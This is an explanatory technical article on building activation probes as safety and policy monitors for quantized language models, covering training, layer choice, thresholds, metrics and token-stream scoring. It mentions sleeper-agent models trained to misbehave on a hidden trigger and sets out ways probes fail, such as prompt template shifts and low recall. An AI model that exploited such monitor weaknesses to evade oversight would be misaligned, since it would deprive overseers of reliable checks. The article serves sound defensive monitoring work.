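# Activation probes on quantized language models as policy and safety classifiers

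## What is an activation probe, and what does it compete with?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes some of a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The probe turns them into a score, such as how likely it is that a request is harmful or that a reply breaks a company's written rules. The language model is called the probe's host model. If the host is processing the text anyway, the probe adds almost no computation because the activations already exist.

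The main alternatives to a probe classify text rather than activations. An operator can prompt a second language model to judge the text, or run a model fine-tuned for moderation. How a probe compares with these depends partly on how the operator stores the probe's host model. Many deployed models are quantized, meaning their numbers are stored in fewer bits than in training, and this shifts their activations slightly from those of the original model.

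### How a request passes through a language model

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether it is too late to return headphones. The software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector on its own. Attention is how the vector at "headphones" can come to carry the fact that the customer wants to return them. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that for one token

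$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector on entering layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

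A probe usually reads the residual stream between two layers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each entry of the vector, plus a constant $b$, and computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 learned numbers beside the host's 8 billion. Small neural probes put a hidden layer, attention or recurrence in place of the single weighted sum, and are still far smaller than the host.

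A probe's designer chooses which tokens to use as well as which layer. Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) attaches probes to the last token's vector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combines the vectors of every token at one layer from the middle of the model.

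The first evidence on which layer to probe favored later layers over middle ones. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studied image classifiers and found that probes on deeper layers were almost always more accurate. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Later layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones, since each layer computes its output from the layer before, but they make that information easier for a weighted sum to extract.

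Those probes, though, predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict. A language model's last layers prepare the next token, which is a different task from judging a refund. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. The paper's explanation is that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet specialised in the training objective. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites consistent findings from multilingual models, in which correlations between representations of different languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the model and then fell, possibly because the middle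 layers represent concepts more, and wording less, than the layers at either end.

This is a reason to start with the middle layers, but it isn't a rule. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the quality of linear probes on Anthropic's Claude models stayed high up to the final layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

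### Three ways to check one reply

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and only a manager may make an exception. The customer has had the headphones for six weeks. The chatbot drafts a friendly reply that promises a full refund. The reply breaks the policy even though it is lawful and harmless.

A generative judge is a language model that receives the text, often with the policy and an instruction to decide, and writes its verdict. Here it might write that the reply violates the policy because six weeks is longer than 30 days and no manager has approved an exception. Ordinary software then extracts the verdict. If the shop extends the limit to 60 days, somebody edits one line of the prompt, and the same reply should pass. The drawback is that every reply requires a second model run, which, Kramár and colleagues point out, can double the cost of a service if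 the judge is about as capable as the host. Some judges don't write freely. McKenzie and colleagues gave theirs two prepared continuations, one for each verdict, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. This yields a graded score and avoids the problem of the model refusing to discuss alarming texts.

A guard model is a separate language model fine-tuned to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Guard models work on text, so, as Duan notes, an operator can easily reuse the same guard with different hosts. But what a guard flags as unsafe depends largely on its training data, which for general-purpose guards covers topics like weapons, self-harm and hate speech, not return windows. An off-the-shelf guard would most likely label the refund reply safe. The shop could fine-tune its own guard on labelled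 replies, but this would require a training run and another model to keep in service.

For a probe, the shop would also need labelled replies. Its engineers would run each reply through the host, save the activations at the chosen layer, and fit the weights so that violations score high and acceptable replies score low. Each check is then a weighted sum of the activations. The probe outputs a number without a reason, and its weights contain no explicit 30-day limit. If the violations in the training set mostly contained phrases like "happy to make an exception", a probe could do well by responding to those phrases, and nobody would notice until the phrasing changed. If the policy changed, the shop would need new labels, or at least a new test.

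Unlike the other two, a probe is also tied to its host model. The same sentence produces different activations in different models, which is why OpenAI trains and tunes its "activation classifiers" separately for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

In the refund example, the host is the chatbot answering the customer. It computes the activations anyway, and the probe can score a reply while the host is still writing it. But one can also run a host purely to classify text. The shop might want to audit emails written by its human staff, or replies from a commercial chatbot whose activations it can't access. It would then feed those texts to an open model with a probe attached, which adds the host's computation to the probe's. This still takes less computation than a judge of the same size, because the host does not have to generate an answer and can stop at the layer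 where the probe sits (layer 31 of 80 is about two fifths of the way through). However, the saving of six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report for their probes applies only where the host is running anyway.

### Measuring a detector

A linear probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as an alarm. A judge that writes only "violates" or "complies" has no threshold to adjust. Recall is the share of violating cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, weighting false alarms on ordinary, unrelated requests most heavily.

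AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random violating case scores above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two violating replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The violating reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a violating and an acceptable reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

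AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ordinary version unreliable at low false-positive rates, and replaced it with a variant that covers rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, ones in which a bad answer could do significant harm. Their favoured probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, their best probe caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier they tried caught about 55%.

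Even a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high, because violations are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its detector has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The same detector would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, like McKenzie and colleagues', because it would raise 90 correct alarms for each false one. Accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that never flags anything would be right about 99.9% of the million requests.

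Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm blocks the request, nearly ten thousand harmless requests are blocked to stop 900 harmful ones. If it only sends the request to a slower and better check, that check handles about eleven thousand requests instead of a million, but never sees the 100 harmful requests the detector missed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a complete system that does refuse requests refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic.

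### From diagnostic to deployed monitor

Alain and Bengio designed their probes to measure a network without influencing it, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points inside it. Researchers later applied probes to safety. Anthropic built linear probes on the residual streams of "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.99 with training examples as generic as yes or no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. By 2025 Cunningham and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues were comparing probes with full language models on cost as well as accuracy, and in 2026 probes became part of commercial services. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the Anthropic system with the 0.05% refusal rate, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges. Kramár and colleagues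 report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Google's Gemini. In February Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced probes to detect cyber misuse alongside Claude Opus 4.6. In July OpenAI followed with activation classifiers for two of its three GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers can pause a reply while a second system checks it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards of a later model, Astra, as building on that work.

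### Why the host is often quantized

Developers usually release a language model with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter it needs about 4 GB, which fits on a modest graphics card. Both figures leave out the working memory for each conversation, the scaling factors that go with low-bit numbers, and any layers that stay at higher precision. Using fewer bits often makes the model faster too, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token.

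Quantization does this by replacing each number with the nearest value on a short list. The list has 256 values for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits, and each group of numbers shares a scaling factor. Some of the names below are number formats, and others are methods for choosing the rounded values. Duan tests probes under all of them except NVFP4.

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| INT8 | 8-bit whole numbers with a shared scale; a widely used version keeps unusually large activations at 16 bits |
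| NF4 | A 4-bit format whose 16 levels suit weights that follow a bell curve |
| GPTQ | A method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error, often at 4 bits |
| AWQ | A method that protects the weights that matter most to large activations by rescaling them before rounding, usually at 4 bits |
| W8A8 | 8 bits for the weights and 8 for the activations that enter each matrix multiplication |
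| NVFP4 | Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scale |

Quantization affects a probe differently depending on whether the scheme rounds only the weights or the activations as well. NF4, GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights, so the host model still computes its activations at higher precision, but from slightly altered weights. W8A8 also rounds the activations before each multiplication, and the common version of INT8 rounds most of them. In a typical implementation, the residual stream stays at 16 bits, so the probe receives a vector of the same length with somewhat different entries.

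A team that monitors a live chatbot seldom chooses the model or its format, since whoever serves the model picks the format for speed and memory. The team may have to take a probe trained on the 16-bit original and use it unchanged on the quantized version, which makes it a frozen probe. A team that runs a model only to classify text can choose the model and format together and train the probe on quantized activations from the start.

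## How is a probe trained on a quantized model?

Training a probe on a quantized model takes the same steps as training one on the 16-bit original, because training the probe doesn't change the host model. The host model turns each example into a vector, and the probe is fitted to the saved vectors. Low-bit weights are hard to fine-tune because rounding can erase the small adjustments that training makes, but the probe avoids this problem because its own weights stay at full precision.

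### Labelling and dividing the examples

The shop's engineers first need a policy precise enough to label replies by. "Refunds within 30 days of delivery" leaves open whether day 30 counts and whether store credit is a refund. If two labellers decide such cases differently, the probe will learn a mix of their interpretations. The engineers then collect replies that follow the policy and replies that break it, preferably in pairs, with one of each answering the same customer, so that the topic doesn't predict the label.

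Anyone training a probe needs to divide the examples before fitting anything. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise violations in 20 areas of regulation and company policy. In each area, they used 40% of the examples to fit the probe, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for a single final test.

Splitting the data at random can inflate the test score if the data contain near-duplicates. For example, a labeller might write one violating reply and make nine more by changing the product. If eight of the ten go into the training set and two into the test set, the probe can get those two right by recognising the sentence. All ten should be in the same set, as should both members of a matched pair. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept examples from the same template or pair together. How much this matters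 depends on what the examples share. In Sadhu and colleagues' data, 68% of test cases cited a rule that also appeared in training, but leaving those cases out changed the AUROC by only 0.006.

### Collecting the activations

Next, the engineers run every example through the host as it will be served. This includes the chat format, meaning the system prompt and the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These are also tokens, so they affect the activations of the tokens that follow.

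The model's precision also matters, though less than one might expect. Duan found that quantization alone does little harm to a frozen probe, while fine-tuning the underlying model does far more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Training on quantized activations is therefore a modest precaution, and it takes no extra work if the engineers have to collect activations anyway. It is more important to train the probe on the exact fine-tuned version that customers will talk to.

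Sadhu and colleagues fitted probes directly on 8-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B because the 16-bit versions, at about 144 GB, did not fit on their 97 GB graphics card. The rest of the procedure stayed the same. The probes reached mean AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.964, compared with 0.948 to 0.963 for ten smaller hosts at 16 bits. This shows that the ordinary procedure works on 8-bit hosts. They didn't run the same two models at 16 bits, so the results don't isolate the effect of rounding on probe performance. They also didn't test any 4-bit hosts.

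One pass through the host produces the activations of every layer, so it makes sense to save several layers and choose among them later. Saving only the last token's activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 260 MB for 1,000 replies at 16 bits per value. *lmprobe*, an open-source library for building probes, stores activations automatically and lets a team share them, so others can train probes without loading the host.

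Keeping every token's vector takes far more space than keeping only the last, and for short texts the last token has done better than simple forms of pooling (combining the vectors of many tokens into one). Sadhu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.952 from the last token, 0.932 from averaging over the response, 0.885 from taking the largest value of each entry across tokens, and 0.853 from averaging over the whole text. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with the average for detecting harmful prompts. On four host models, the last token scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher in F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that really are violations), here on a scale of 0 to 100. Attention and recurrent probes, which learn how to combine tokens, are mainly of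 interest for longer texts.

The last preparation is to standardise the activations. For each entry $j$ of the vector,

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the training examples. Some entries of the residual stream are much larger than others, and without this step the penalty on large weights, described below, would favour them. The engineers compute $m_j$ and $s_j$ from the training part only and store them with the probe, which needs the same numbers in service.

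### Four ways to fit a probe

From here on, $x$ is the prepared activation of one text. Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights of a linear probe. With $y_i = 1$ for a violating example and $y_i = -1$ for a compliant one, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i c_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)}\right)$$

The sum is small when violating examples score high and compliant ones score low. The first term penalises large weights (L2 regularisation). It is included because a few hundred examples cannot determine 4,096 weights. Many different settings would separate the training data perfectly, and most would do worse on new texts. A smaller $C$ strengthens the penalty. The class weights $c_i$ let a rare class count as much in total as a common one.

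The difference of class means needs no optimisation. If $\mu_v$ and $\mu_c$ are the average activations of the violating and compliant examples, the direction $d$, the score $s$ and a first threshold $t$ are

$$d = \frac{\mu_v - \mu_c}{\lVert \mu_v - \mu_c\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = d\cdot x, \qquad t = d\cdot\frac{\mu_v + \mu_c}{2}$$

A small example with two-dimensional activations shows how this works, leaving out standardisation. Suppose the compliant examples are (2, 1) and (3, 1) and the violating ones are (1, 3) and (0, 3). Their means are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 3). Subtracting the compliant mean from the violating mean gives (−2, 2), and dividing by its length, 2.83, gives the unit direction towards violation, (−0.707, 0.707). The midpoint between the means, (1.5, 2), scores 0.354, which is used as the threshold. A new text at (1, 2) scores −0.707 + 1.414 = 0.707, which is above the threshold,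 so the probe flags it.

A network with one hidden layer replaces the single weighted sum with several, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results:

$$s(x) = \sigma\left(v\cdot\max(0,\, Wx + a) + b\right)$$

With 64 hidden units on an activation of 4,096 entries, it has 262,273 numbers to learn instead of 4,097. In return it can learn combinations that a linear probe can't. Suppose the shop's policy also requires the chatbot to grant refunds within the 30 days. Then a promise breaks the policy after day 30 and a refusal breaks it before. If one entry of the activation recorded the delay and another the promise, no weighted sum of the two could separate violations from the rest, but a few hidden units could. (Whether the host has already computed the combination, so that a linear probe can read it off, is a separate matter.)

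The fourth method compares a text with a prototype of each class, namely the class mean. Plain distance to the nearer mean gives the same verdicts as the difference-of-means probe. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the examples vary within a class:

$$D_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)}$$

Here $k$ is the class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the entries vary around their class mean and how they vary together. A difference counts less in directions where examples of the same class differ a lot.

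In the small example, members of each class differ only in their first coordinate. The variances are 0.25 and 0, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal. Adding 0.25 gives variances of 0.5 and 0.25. The text at (1, 2) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 8.5 from the compliant mean and 4.5 from the violating one, so this probe flags it too. The two methods disagree about a text at (0.5, 1.2). Its difference-of-means score is 0.495, above the threshold, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8.16 from the compliant mean and 12.96 from the violating one, so the Mahalanobis probe does not flag it. The text resembles the violating examples mainly in the first coordinate, which also varies within each class.

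Inverting the covariance matrix of real activations raises the same difficulty. A covariance matrix for 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct values, far more than a few hundred examples can determine, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues use an estimate that serves the same purpose as the added constant. When both classes share one $\Sigma$, comparing the distances is equivalent to using a linear probe with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_v - \mu_c)$. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Probe researchers use the term "whitening" for rescaling activations by their covariance.

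Logistic regression is a sensible default. Sadhu and colleagues found that it matched or beat the difference of means at every training size from 2 to 200 pairs, but the margin at ten pairs was only 0.003 AUROC. The difference of means also has nothing to tune and takes seconds to refit, so it is good enough for a first look or for a host model that changes often.

A hidden layer makes a probe more flexible but does not reliably improve it. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, it raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.966, but it also flagged 22% of a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, compared with 18% for the difference of means. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found it better than logistic regression on two host models and worse on two others. A hidden layer is worth trying when there are thousands of labels and a linear probe has clearly stopped improving.

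The two groups disagree on the Mahalanobis distance. Using the last layer of four hosts, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that it raised average F1 by 6 to 10 points over plain distance. It also beat logistic regression by 1.0 to 2.6 points on three of the hosts and was about equal on the fourth. Sadhu and colleagues gained nothing from LDA or whitening, and LDA failed badly with only two pairs. The difference is most likely due to the amount of data, since a covariance matrix takes many examples to estimate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 prompts, while Sadhu and colleagues used at most 200 pairs per area. Prototypes also suit a policy with several categories of violation, since adding a category mostly requires computing one more mean.

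### Which layer separates best

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For each task, they fitted an LDA direction at every layer with 500 examples, half of them unsafe, and picked the layer with the highest AUROC on another 100. They then trained the final probe at that layer only. To check the choice, they also trained and tested a probe at every other layer. In every model and task they checked, the probe at the chosen layer was within 0.015 AUROC of the best one.

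Their results for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, show why the exact choice of layer matters little. Layer 0 refers to the vector before the first layer, and the figures are AUROCs on test data.

| Task | Layer 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Social media policies | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
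| Prompt injection | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The AUROC rises steeply over the first several layers and then stays nearly flat. A hundred validation examples are enough to rule out the early layers but too few to rank the later ones, because an AUROC near 0.9 then has a standard error of about 0.03. Ermellino and colleagues tested generative models of at most 3 billion parameters. Sadhu and colleagues tested host models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the best layer at a similar relative depth in most of them, with the Qwen3.5 family as an exception. In their main host model, using one layer for all 20 areas lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01.

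Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer. They compute the probability of harm $P_\ell(x)$ from the prototypes at each layer $\ell$ and combine the results:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_\ell w_\ell\, P_\ell(x)\right)$$

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights $w_\ell$ pushes many of them to zero, so that only some layers contribute. Compared with using prototypes at the last layer alone, this raised average F1 by 3.4 points on Mistral-7B, 2.1 on Llama-8B, 0.7 on OLMo2-7B and 0.6 on Qwen3-8B. But the last layer is a weak baseline, and some of the gain may come from reading earlier layers rather than from combining them. That would fit the large gain on Mistral, whose learned weights are concentrated in the middle layers, and the small gain on OLMo, whose weights are concentrated in the final ones. It fits Qwen less well, because its weights are also concentrated in the middle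 layers and it gained the least. A comparison with the best single layer, chosen on validation data, would show how much the combination itself adds.

Whichever approach the engineers take, they must not use the test data to choose the layer. The layer-sweep example in *lmprobe*'s documentation picks the best layer using prompts and labels named as test data, and reporting that layer's score on the same prompts would overstate the probe's performance. If 32 layers all had a true score of 0.90 and each measurement had an independent error of 0.03, the best layer would appear to score about 0.96. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

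Choosing the best layer on validation data can raise the test score even of a direction that was never trained. Sadhu and colleagues took random directions, used validation data to choose the best of 17 layers for each, and got an average AUROC of 0.71 on the test data. A random direction correlates slightly positively with violations at some layers and slightly negatively at others, and the search favours the positive ones. So a probe that scores 0.75 after a similar search is only slightly better than a random direction, even though it is well above 0.5. A lexical baseline is also useful, because the words alone may be enough to identify violations.

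### How many examples are enough

Training a probe for a narrow task takes surprisingly few labelled examples. Sadhu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.888 with two pairs of examples, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, compared with 0.952 with the full training split. Which ten pairs they drew made little difference. But these counts exclude the labelled examples used to choose the layer and the threshold, and apply to only one area at a time. When the researchers drew ten pairs in total from a mixture of ten datasets and tested on another dataset, the AUROC was 0.556, barely above chance. With ten pairs from each dataset, it was 0.707.

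Broader tasks reward more data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their multi-layer probe on random samples of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the average F1 over eight test sets:

| Host | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-8B | 82.7 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.6 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

On every host model, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples improved the probe more than increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000. Ermellino and colleagues found a similar levelling off when detecting implicit hate speech with Llama-3.2-3B. F1 rose from 0.736 with 100 examples per class to 0.756 with 250, but only to 0.766 with 5,000.

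Often only one class is short of examples. A shop may have thousands of acceptable replies and five that broke the policy. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the extra examples of the larger class are useful or whether it is better to train on equal numbers. The tasks were to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 legitimate emails available, and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest answers available.

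With one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers), using all the negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. For linear probes, the researchers used logistic regression with $C = 1$ and class weights that balanced the two classes, so with five spam emails, each counted as much as 350 legitimate ones.

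They also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them to ten or twenty times the original number made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote the spam. Synthetic examples belong in the same data split as the originals they imitate.

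Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The benefit of extra negatives also did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where, with one to ten positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3 percentage points. Training on a handful of positives also leaves none for testing the probe. The researchers fixed the layer and other settings in advance to save positives for training, but they still had a full test set. A team with only five examples of violations could train a probe but would have almost no idea of its recall.

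### Setting the threshold and testing

Engineers should set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate and finding the matching score on data reserved for this. With 1,000 acceptable replies, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is the score that ten of them exceed. Because ten is so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Aiming for 0.1% takes many thousands of acceptable replies. The midpoint between the class means seldom suits a service, because it ignores how much harm false alarms do. A logistic probe's output of 0.5 also doesn't mean a 50% chance of violation if the training data or class weights made violations look far more common than they are.

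Those replies should come from the traffic the probe will run on. Sadhu and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate in one regulatory area and applied them in the others. The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.943. The typical false-positive rate was 7%, but it exceeded 25% for about one in twenty pairs of areas. A shop that starts selling insurance may be able to keep its probe's weights, but it should set a new threshold.

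The engineers then test the probe once, with its layer, weights and threshold fixed. If they dislike the result, change something and test again, they have turned the test set into another validation set and need a new test set.

### Errors between training and service

A probe can pass its test and still fail in deployment because the live system computes something slightly different. One cause is a reversed sign. In the worked example a high score means violation, and guard models usually give high scores to unsafe texts, but Sadhu and colleagues define their direction so that a high score means compliance. Mixing the two conventions turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05. Sadhu and colleagues caught one such reversal during development by checking every AUROC against a reference implementation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' formula for turning distances into probabilities lacks a minus sign as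 printed, so copying it literally would give the more distant class the higher probability. Running one obvious violation and one obviously acceptable reply through the live system is enough to expose a reversal.

A different prompt template is harder to notice, because the scores still look reasonable. The AUROC stayed close to 0.947 when Sadhu and colleagues reworded the instruction, shortened it to one line or used the host's own chat format, but it dropped to 0.668 when they moved the rule to the end, so that the last token no longer followed the description of the case. Serving software can cause a similar shift without anyone editing the prompt, for instance by adding the marker that opens the chatbot's turn or by cutting off the end of a long text. Layer numbering can also differ. Sadhu and colleagues count the vector before the first layer as layer 0, so a library that starts counting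 at the first layer's output would read one layer too late. Engineers can find these mismatches by sending the same few dozen texts through the training code and the live service, then comparing the tokens first and the scores second.

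## How are long conversations and streams of tokens scored?

Reading only the last token works well when a text is short and complete. But a support session can run to thousands of tokens, and the promise that broke the policy may be far back by the time the session ends. While the chatbot is still writing, there is no last token yet. A linear probe can score every token as it arrives, but the shop has to decide about a whole request, reply or session, so it needs a rule for combining many scores into one.

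### Averages, maxima and windows

Suppose a probe gives two twelve-token replies the raw scores below (before $\sigma$), where positive scores count towards a violation. Reply A briefly promises a late refund. Reply B is acceptable, but the probe misjudges one of its tokens.

- Reply A: −3, −3, −2, −3, 2, 3, 3, 2, −3, −2, −3, −3
- Reply B: −3, −2, −3, −3, −2, 4, −3, −3, −2, −3, −3, −2

The last column of the table adds 108 harmless tokens to the end of Reply A, with an average score of −2.75.

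| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Longer Reply A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest mean of four neighbouring tokens | 2.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest exponential moving average | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The mean ranks A above B only while both are short. Once A continues politely for another 108 tokens, its mean falls below B's, so no threshold on the mean can flag A without also flagging B. The maximum doesn't depend on how much harmless text surrounds the promise, but it ranks B's single error above A's four-token promise. The rolling mean in the third row separates the replies best, because the promise lasts for several tokens and the error does not.

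Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely as the text grows. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token replies trigger an alarm, compared with about 63% of harmless 100,000-token sessions.

The exponential moving average (EMA) in the last row updates a running value with each new score $s_t$:

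$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)e_{t-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule for probes, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The newest token then gets half the weight, which is why B's error lifts the average as high as 0.8. A smaller $\alpha$ would smooth more and react more slowly. The EMA is attractive because the server has to store only one number per conversation.

### Training on one label per exchange

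All of these rules can be applied to a probe after training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also changes the training, because labellers judge a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies open with the same thanks for getting in touch, and only one goes on to promise a late refund. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening counts as a violation in one example and as acceptable in the other, so the probe can do no better than give those harmless words a probability of 0.5.

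The remedy has two parts. Let $z_t = w\cdot x_t + b$ be the raw score at token $t$. The first part averages the last $M$ scores, and the second weights the loss at each position by how strongly the smoothed score points towards harm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big)$$

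BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses, and $y$ is the label of the exchange. The Anthropic team used $M = 16$ and $\tau = 1$. A very small $\tau$ would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large one would weight all positions almost equally.

If three positions have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3, their weights are about 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.5%. When the exchange is harmful, scoring its harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. When the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the one false alarm, where the loss is also largest. This suits a live service, where a single alarm blocks everything after it. Weighting by the absolute value of the score wouldn't work, because it would penalise the probe for correctly giving the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a strongly negative score.

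The team tested variants of the training loss on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed the most attacks when trained with neither smoothing nor weighting. Each helped alone, and using both worked best. In deployment, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window, so the system doesn't have to store the last 16 scores for every conversation. The team also used the EMA in its tests, so the results include any drop in performance from switching rules after training.

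### Learning which tokens count

So far every token has the same standing until the probe has scored it. An attention probe learns separately how relevant a token is and what it says about harm. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small network first turns each activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. One attention head then computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

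The learned query vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines its contribution to the score. With several heads, each has its own $q$ and $v$, and the probe adds up their outputs. Scoring a stream this way takes little compute and memory. Since $q$ never changes, each new token adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator, and the server stores only those two sums per head.

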